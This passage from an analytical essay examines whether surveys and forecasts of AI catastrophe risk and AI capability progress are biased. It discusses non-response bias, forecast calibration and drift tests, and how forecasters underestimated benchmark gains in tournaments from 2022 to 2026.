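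The least familiar respondents were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that better communication should start by teaching the concepts. That assumes people are unconcerned because they don't know the subject, but they could just as easily avoid reading about it because they are unconcerned. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They averaged 1.57 when asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

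Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Karger and Tetlock's superforecasters spent months discussing the risk with domain experts, with incentives to persuade them, and the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. But 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so few of the less worried respondents think the subject doesn't deserve attention.

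The same reasoning applies to AI research in general, though critics of AI safety don't usually take it that far. Someone who thinks AI will do more harm than good is unlikely to spend a career building it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of AI researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in a government survey. Nine per cent of the researchers thought the risks were greater, against 28 per cent of the public. The researchers may be better informed, but they also chose this work, and their income and standing depend on it. A panel of AI researchers will therefore over-represent people who like AI, just as a panel of safety researchers will over-represent people who fear it. No obvious group has the relevant knowledge without having been selected in a similar way.

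Superforecasters come closest to a neutral group of experts, since they earned their title on questions that had nothing to do with AI. But those questions mostly resolved within a year or two and concerned familiar kinds of events. Someone who has learned to expect things to stay roughly as they are will do well on most such questions, but would do very badly if things changed greatly.

### Who answers the questionnaire

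Survey results may also depend on which of the invited experts choose to reply. Dietterich, who declined AI Impacts' invitation, objected in particular to questions that told him to assume someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. He thinks many researchers don't take that for granted, and that almost any answer given under that assumption would support an alarming conclusion. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) made the more general point that researchers who aren't worried may never have opened the questionnaire.

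Suppose that, of 100 respondents, the ten most worried took part only to raise the alarm. Removing them would move the median only to the old 45th percentile, because the middle of the remaining 90 is the person who ranked 45th from the least worried. In 2023 the 45th percentile was also 5 per cent, so the median would not have changed. The mean is much more sensitive to extreme answers. In the fourth survey it was 18.3 per cent, and if the most worried tenth had averaged 80 per cent, removing them would have cut it to about 11 per cent.

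That reassurance covers only the people who answered. In 2023, 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited replied. The median for everyone invited would be zero if all the others put the risk at zero, and 100 per cent if they all put it at 100 per cent. The replies alone can't rule out either case, so any claim about AI researchers in general depends on an assumption about those who didn't reply.

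We can calculate how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to change the survey's median. In the fourth survey, about ten in every 100 researchers replied, and roughly a quarter of those, two or three people, put the risk at 1 per cent or less. For the median of all 100 to be that low, 47 or 48 of the 90 nonrespondents, about 53 per cent, would have to agree. They would need to be about twice as likely as respondents to give such a low estimate, which is a big difference but not an absurd one. Bringing the median below 10 per cent would take a much smaller difference. Since 49 per cent of respondents were already below 10, a bare majority of nonrespondents would be enough. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the typical AI researcher's estimate is above 1 per cent, but poor evidence that it is 10 per cent rather than 5.

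AI Impacts has done more than most pollsters to show that researchers who don't answer its surveys are not very different from those who do. It wrote to each researcher individually, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, sent reminders and paid respondents $50. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the response rate hardly changed.

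About 15 per cent of the people who opened the 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire left without answering anything. Even if all of them left for Dietterich's reasons and would have put the risk at almost zero, including them would lower the median only to the answer at about the 41st percentile of the actual respondents. So people who objected after seeing the questionnaire cannot have distorted the result very much. Many more people ignored the email altogether, and most of them could not have known what the questions would be.

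AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median risk was again 5 per cent. This is its best evidence that the headline figure does not depend on activists, because these people can hardly have taken the survey to spread a long-held fear. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said that the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

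This answers the charge that too many worried people took the survey, but not the charge that thoughtful sceptics stayed away, since removing enthusiasts doesn't add the missing sceptics. Dietterich, for example, had evidently considered the issue and rejected AI Impacts' framing of it. AI Impacts thinks there are few people like him, but its evidence is thin. In 2024 it gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Out of many thousands, twelve used it, and two mentioned consequences they feared from such research. One complaint was that long-term risks were drawing attention away from present problems.

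In the best-known survey of expert opinion, AI Impacts could compare respondents with non-respondents on some characteristics, and it found errors in both directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so a balanced sample might have produced a more alarming figure. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, as she did, which would leave a more junior sample. She also objects that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who have seen the newest systems, because those companies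 now publish less in the venues it draws on.

Some critics are suspicious of the survey because AI Impacts has taken money from funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with extinction. Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents to reduce bias. Her reply is persuasive against the charge of tampering with the results, but less relevant to the choice of subject, since a group with other interests might never have asked about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about it, and their headline finding was different.

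Their survey is more vulnerable to non-response bias than the one they criticise. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts every questionnaire that someone started. The 4,260 replies they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. The extinction question couldn't have put people off, because they didn't ask it, but researchers who care about AI's effects on society were probably more willing to fill in a long, unpaid questionnaire about them.

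In the fourth survey, about 760 published AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Grace's main justification for the surveys is that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried, and her data refute that claim whatever the researchers who didn't respond think. She calls the numbers rough estimates and doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts.

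### Selection among arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who is sceptical of high estimates of AI risk, warned in a 2023 essay that outsiders who judge the arguments for themselves, rather than count experts, still face a selection effect. A small, clever community has spent years building arguments that AI will be catastrophic, he wrote, and no comparable community has worked as hard on arguments that it won't.

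Suppose ten able people examine the case for AI doom. Five find it convincing, change careers and write papers that improve it. The other five find a flaw and go back to their own work. A later reader will find a large, sophisticated literature on one side and a few dismissive remarks on the other. Even if she weighs everything in print fairly, she may end up too worried, because the objections that would have changed her mind were never written down.

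One reply to Sempere was that every widespread claim passes through some filter of this kind. Many people on both sides have argued about AI risk for decades, it continued, so selection should only mean that a reader has to spend a little longer finding the best counterarguments. That works for objections someone has written down, and some people in the worried community do write them down. Grace told Scientific American that she had produced one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. But Sempere is concerned about objections that nobody bothered to develop, which a reader can't find by searching. He can't show that these exist or are any good, though, and a reader who lowered her estimate of the risk for every imaginable missing argument could dismiss any new danger before looking at it.

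The filter has probably also weakened since he wrote. Companies now have a lot of money at stake in the claim that AI is safe enough to sell, and critics of "doomers" can find a large audience. A sceptic with a strong objection therefore has more reason to publish it than when few people outside the community were paying attention.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they have all read the same things. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 per cent, the same as in the latest survey of researchers. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, which includes the published polls. A researcher who half remembers a headline about 5 per cent may similarly repeat that figure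 when asked for a number partway through a long questionnaire.

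## How could one tell which way a group of experts errs?

A survey shows what experts estimate, but not whether the estimate is too high or too low. The best way to find out is to compare it with the outcome. When the outcome is decades away, researchers can still check how forecasts change over time, whether experts answer differently when their reputations or salaries depend on what they say, and what their reports leave out. These methods detect different faults, and most can also make an unbiased group look biased.

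### Signed error and calibration

Suppose two groups forecast an AI system's scores on five tests.

| Actual score | Group A's forecast | Group A's error | Group B's forecast | Group B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −10 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | −10 | 70 | +20 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | 75 | +15 |
| 70 | 60 | −10 | 50 | −20 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 | 65 | −15 |
| **Average error** | | **−10** | | **0** |

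Group A was 10 points too low every time, which is bias. Group B usually missed by more, but its errors cancel out, so they are noise. The mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That is 100 plus 0 for group A and 0 plus 250 for group B. A ranking by accuracy would put the biased group first, so finding which way a group errs requires keeping the sign of each error.

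Adding forecasters doesn't remove a bias they all share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. A thousand forecasters with group A's bias would still be 10 points low on average. Adding questions does make a bias easier to detect. If errors vary by about 16 points, as group B's do, an average error of 5 points in one direction on a handful of questions could easily be luck. It takes about forty independent questions for an average error of that size to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking it seriously.

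The same method works for probabilities if we count an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their average signed errors ranged from +0.07 to +0.14, so all three gave "yes" too much probability on average. For AI risk, the researcher must also decide which answer is alarming. Giving "yes" too much probability overstates the danger if the question is whether an AI system will cause a disaster, but understates it if the question is whether a safeguard will hold.

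An average can hide errors that occur only at one end of the scale. A group might judge even chances well but give 1 per cent to events that happen 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because its members fear sounding dramatic. To check calibration, researchers sort forecasts into sets by probability, such as those near 1 per cent and those near 10 per cent, and count how many of the events in each set happened. Each set needs many questions. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence itself, so nobody can check their calibration on it.

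A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals choosing a Pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in picking the winner. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, 10 per cent each and the others 0.5 per cent each. She looks worse calibrated, because one in five of her 10 per cent forecasts comes true rather than one in ten. Neither forecaster's probabilities are much too high or too low overall, since they add up to 100 per cent for the first and 97.5 per cent for the second, and exactly one cardinal wins.

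Paleka and colleagues also show that a forecaster can earn a good overall score while knowing nothing useful about rare disasters. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose a test has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. Someone who foresees every rare event perfectly but guesses on the even-odds questions scores about 0.125. Someone with no insight into the rare events but modest skill on the even-odds questions does better, scoring about 0.1.

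### Forecasts that drift

If a group's estimates of danger consistently rose across unrelated questions, they were probably too low to begin with. A rational forecast can change a great deal, but nobody should be able to predict the direction, because a forecaster who expects to say 20 per cent next year already has reason to say it now. This test is attractive for catastrophe estimates because it can be applied before the outcome is known.

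*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), adds a rule about the size of the changes. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement in a probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at certainty. If a forecast moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). This difference averages zero because a rational forecaster expects q to equal p on average.

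Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with two coin tosses in the 2019 working version of their paper. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25 per cent, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50 per cent and then moves to 0 or 100 per cent, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, as the rule requires.

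Augenblick and Rabin applied the rule to forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Such excess movement means that forecasts tend to slip back towards 50 per cent, as they do when people overreact to news. It does not directly measure a lean, and Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one outcome. The simplest is to average the signed changes in the forecasts over many questions.

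A single series of rising forecasts is weak evidence that the forecaster started too low. Suppose AI will acquire some dangerous ability in three years only if current training methods keep working in each of them, and the chance of that is 50 per cent each year. The rational forecast starts at 12.5 per cent. If the methods keep working, it rises to 25, then 50, then 100, and the forecaster appears to have been too low three times running. But seven times out of eight the methods fail and the forecast falls to zero. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances a little, so if he wins, the forecast will have risen steadily without any error. The worried researchers who kept raising their estimates up to 2026 may have been too slow, or their estimates may have been reasonable all along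 and risen because events happened to go that way.

Dates can mislead in the opposite direction. A forecaster who gives a breakthrough a 10 per cent chance every year will expect it, on average, in ten years. If it hasn't happened a year later, she will still expect it in ten years. Her forecast has no predictable drift, because each year she has a 90 per cent chance of moving the date back by one year and a 10 per cent chance of seeing the breakthrough arrive nine years early. Critics may still mock her because the date keeps receding. To judge whether such revisions are too large, a researcher also needs to know how wide a range of dates the forecaster thought possible.

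Even a real drift in forecasts needn't come from a fear of sounding dramatic. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Experts who receive several strong signals of rapid AI progress could therefore raise their forecasts too slowly, and the same habit would make them too slow to lower their forecasts after a string of failures. The test also requires surveying the same people each time, because the median can rise without anyone changing their mind if each survey samples different researchers.

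### Names and salaries

Jacob Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in public than in private. To test this, a pollster could give a group of researchers identically worded questions, promising anonymity to a randomly chosen half and telling the other half that their names will appear beside their answers. Higher risk estimates from the anonymous half would mean that people play down their fears in public, and lower estimates would mean that they exaggerate them.

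In this experiment, the researchers with the most to hide may refuse to answer under their own names, which would make the two halves no longer comparable. Others may not trust the promise of anonymity, especially if the questionnaire arrives at a work address. To avoid these problems, pollsters who study sensitive subjects give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe". They ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and no one has revealed their own view of it.

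However, anonymity only uncovers beliefs that people know they are hiding, so it would miss the sincere caution that Brysse and colleagues described.

Researchers can also compare people with different incentives, such as company employees and academics. Since beliefs influence which job people choose, it is better to follow the same people through a change of incentives and compare them with colleagues whose incentives stayed the same. If people who left a company raised their public estimates of the risk from 10 to 25 per cent while those who stayed went from 10 to 20, only 5 of the 15 points could be due to leaving. Even those 5 points might reflect a new belief rather than the new incentives, as part of Hinton's change of tone did when he left Google. The vesting of shares would be a better change to study, since the company sets the date in advance.

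Disagreement between two groups doesn't alone show which of them is wrong. Employees' estimate of 5 per cent and former employees' estimate of 15 per cent could both be too low. Rewarding good forecasts doesn't always produce honest answers either. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had shaped his answers to maximise his chance of coming first, not the chance of each answer being right. A prize for first place rewards bold bets, so competitors' forecasts may be more extreme than their beliefs.

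### What a document leaves out

When a report has no forecasts that can be checked against outcomes yet, a reader can list the things its authors mention but leave out of their total, and ask whether each would raise or lower it. For example, the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise would have been higher if it had included the missing ice flow.

Looking for what an assessment leaves out is a less reliable test of bias for AI, because some omissions understate the danger and others overstate it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Treating that figure as the total risk of bioterrorism would understate the danger, because it excludes organised groups. But a forecast that includes the attackers AI might help and omits the vaccines it might speed up would overstate the danger. Critics will find the kind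 of omission that fits the bias they expect. One safeguard would be to have people on both sides list the omissions before anyone works out which way each one shifts the estimate.

### Who chooses the questions

Even over a long record of resolved forecasts, how accurate a group looks depends on which questions were asked. In the 2022 tournament for superforecasters and domain experts, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions favour people who expect little change, while questions about fast-rising AI test scores would favour people who expect rapid change.

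A verdict on forecasters' accuracy can depend heavily on which questions are sampled. When a critic claimed that Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were hardly better than chance, Metaculus replied that the claim depended on sampling a small subset of its questions, or on another questionable assumption, though it was defending its own product. In ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters that Paleka and colleagues examined, just over half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

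Checking forecasts too early can make unbiased experts look biased. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because nobody could have confirmed a "no" before 2036. Evaluations of AI forecasts are especially prone to this error. If experts predict that AI will reach each of twenty milestones around 2035 and someone checks in 2026, every milestone already reached will have arrived early. A critic who scores only those will conclude that the experts underestimated the pace of progress, even if half of the twenty eventually arrive late. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the check.

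Errors on related questions also tend to share a cause. An expert who failed to foresee one improvement in training could give forecasts that are too low for mathematics, programming and science tests all at once. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, forty questions carry about as much information as four and a half independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above five. Forty questions would reveal a 5-point lean if the errors were independent, but with this correlation they are far too few. The drift test has the same problem, since a hundred rising forecasts may all depend on the same training methods continuing to work.

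Forecasters can share errors too. In Spiro's study, the errors of the three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both say 50 per cent will always miss in the same direction. But experts who have read the same work and have the same employers probably share some errors.

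### Warnings and precautions

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an expert says that a certain kind of AI model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a serious accident without safeguards and a 5 per cent chance with them. The developer adds the safeguards and no accident happens. If the same thing happens with ten models, a critic who remembers only the 30 per cent figure will think the expert predicted three accidents, when the expected number with safeguards was 0.5.

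Experts can record in advance how likely a disaster is with and without a given safeguard, and then be scored on the forecast whose condition came true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated how the risk of an epidemic would change with particular AI abilities and with particular safeguards. Forecasters are then not unfairly blamed when a safeguard prevents the disaster they warned about. They can credibly claim that their warning worked only if their forecast named the safeguard beforehand and somebody then adopted it. The forecast whose condition did not come true remains untested.

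People can also have good reason to act as if a danger were likelier than they think it is. If missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions make sense whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. A company that restricts a model over a 5 per cent chance of danger hasn't overestimated that chance. A published number can be set high for the same reason. Suppose an engineer thinks each centimetre by which a sea wall is too low is nine times as bad as each centimetre by which it is too high. She should plan for a level that the sea has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. The sea will usually stay below that figure, so the signed error will usually be positive, even though the engineer's belief was sound.

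Scientists who suffer more from a false alarm than from a false reassurance have a reason to understate the danger. They may publish a low figure even when their private estimate is accurate, and a government that takes the published figure for their best guess will underprepare. The remedy in this case is to protect the scientists from unfair attacks rather than to give them better evidence.

To separate belief from precaution, one can ask experts for a probability and a recommendation separately, and score the probability under a rule that rewards honesty. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes the condition such a rule must meet, which is that forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating what they believe. The Brier score meets it. Someone who believes the probability is 5 per cent expects a score of 0.0475 from saying so, and a worse score of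 0.07 from saying 20 per cent. This only works if the question will resolve and the forecaster cares about the score, and nobody could collect a reward for having predicted extinction.

### Rare catastrophes

A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about which of two low estimates of its risk is right. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent without certain AI abilities and 1.5 per cent with them. If two people disagreed over which figure applied to some catastrophe, the fivefold difference would matter greatly for policy. But a year without the event has a probability of 99.7 per cent on one view and 98.5 per cent on the other, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012.

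It would take about 247 quiet years, or ln 20 divided by ln(0.997/0.985), to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. After ten quiet years, someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would put only 53 per cent on the lower one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, cancelling the evidence of about 133 quiet years. The calculation also overstates the strength of this evidence, because it assumes that the risk stays constant for two and a half centuries while AI changes from month to month. For extinction the evidence is weaker still, because only survivors can keep a record, so no record could ever include an extinction.

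Near-term forecasts can therefore inform a catastrophe estimate only if an argument links the two. In one such argument, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. An experiment could show how many graduates gain the ability, and so whether experts had overestimated that number. But experts who got that number right could still be badly wrong about the chance of an epidemic, because the experiment could not show how many of those graduates would want to use the ability.

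Without an argument connecting the two, a good record on short-term questions gives little reason to trust either the concerned or the sceptics more on long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how twenty-two people who disagreed about AI tried to make the connection directly, by looking for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe.

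The answers to such questions can expose an inconsistency long before 2030. Suppose a participant puts the risk at 20 per cent, and says she would raise it to 30 if some event happened and lower it to 15 if it didn't. A rational forecaster doesn't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, so to be consistent she must give the event a one-in-three chance. If she gives it only 10 per cent, her present estimate of the risk should be 16.5 per cent, and she has to change at least one of her figures.

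## Have experts underestimated the speed of AI progress?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities that have resolved since 2022 were too low, though some forecasters were much further off than others. The fullest record comes from the tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

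### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, and QuALITY tests whether a model has understood a long passage. Language models scored much higher on all three than the forecasters had expected. The fourth question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

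| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, which would mean they thought the real course of events practically impossible. The domain experts' figures would imply about 1 in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended largely on whether language models would keep getting better at reasoning. A forecaster who learned in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold within three years would surely have raised her forecast for MATH too. If the least likely outcome could happen only when the other three did, the superforecasters'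 chance for all four would equal their chance for that one, 2.3 per cent, which is more than 700 times the figure for independent outcomes. We can't work out from the separate forecasts where between those two figures the superforecasters' joint estimate lay.

So the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Even for a perfectly calibrated group, an event given a 10 per cent chance happens one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have been unlucky. The domain experts also expected lower scores than the models achieved, but they considered such results 25 per cent likely, so the outcome was not a great surprise.

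The Olympiad question also slightly exaggerates the lean towards slow progress, because a question about a date can resolve early only if AI succeeds early. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they asked how high scores would be. Without the Olympiad question, the averages rise to about 12 per cent for superforecasters and 30 per cent for experts, so the lean is still clear.

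General pessimism about technology does not explain why forecasters underestimated AI progress, because the same tournament produced forecasts for green technology that were much too hopeful. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. They captured 0.01 million. The domain experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, and this happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate, but two climate questions are too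 few to establish that.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. On AI, however, the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

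Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat a rule predicting no change, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions concerned quantities that moved slowly and steadily, which suits the trend rule, so its success over the whole set doesn't establish that it would have predicted the AI scores well. But it does suggest that forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from a trend, and the belief that the trend can't continue often isn't specific enough.

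The superforecasters' low forecasts of AI scores are a poor reason to adjust their 0.4 per cent risk estimate, because short-term accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

### What a later panel expected

A second group of forecasts helps show whether 2022 was bad luck. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in June 2025. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

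In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low, and the forecast for 2030 was matched almost five years early.

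The percentages make the evidence look more precise than it is. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one, and they had solved three different problems between them. The median expert's forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two solved problems, so it was three too low. The forecast was still wrong, because the institute will score it against the best result, which can't fall below 33 per cent. But an error of three problems on such a small test is weaker evidence about programming ability in general than the gap between 14 and 33 per cent suggests.

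Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also suggest that experts underestimated progress. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 75 per cent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50. In July 2026 the UN panel reported a best score of 88 per cent. The experts' forecast covered only the three easier tiers of the benchmark. If the panel's figure also includes the hardest problems, they would tend to lower the score, so 88 per cent would exceed the forecast either way. Only 23 per cent of the experts had expected AI to reach 90 per cent by 2030.

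In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of task that AI models would be able to complete with 80 per cent success, as measured by METR, by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert's forecast will prove too low if the best figure rises by more than about another tenth by the end of the year.

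An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, the pace that Bengio and colleagues had taken from the longer record. If the 4.6-month doubling time in the UN panel's chart applied to this measure too, the figure would reach about 5.3 hours by the end of the year. The experts may therefore have made a reasonable forecast from the older trend, as the International Report did.

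Their longer forecast is harder to justify in this way. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. But a system that reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept improving at the slower pace would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Either the typical expert expected a marked slowdown, or many experts had not compared their two answers.

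The institute also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a changing set of forecasting questions. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a critique by the forecasting firm Good Judgment of how the institute summarised the answers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that by July 2026 an analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters. It also reports that in September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and machines.

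This question could still resolve close to the superforecasters' date, because AI has drawn level but not yet won. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead had been about 20 points a year earlier. If any forecast here is too slow, it is probably the public's date of 2033.

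Forecasts also varied widely around the panel's medians. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on the hard programming problems by 2030. The experts as a group expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance to the institute's "rapid" scenario for 2030 and a 28 per cent chance to one in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities. The 28 per cent figure looks too high given the benchmark results, but those results do not show that the company heads were right, because a system can exceed the experts' forecast for a programming test and still fall far short of what the executives predicted.

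### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already believed that AI would advance quickly predicted benchmark scores much more accurately. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to predict AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year, using figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

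| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended AI research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | −20 |

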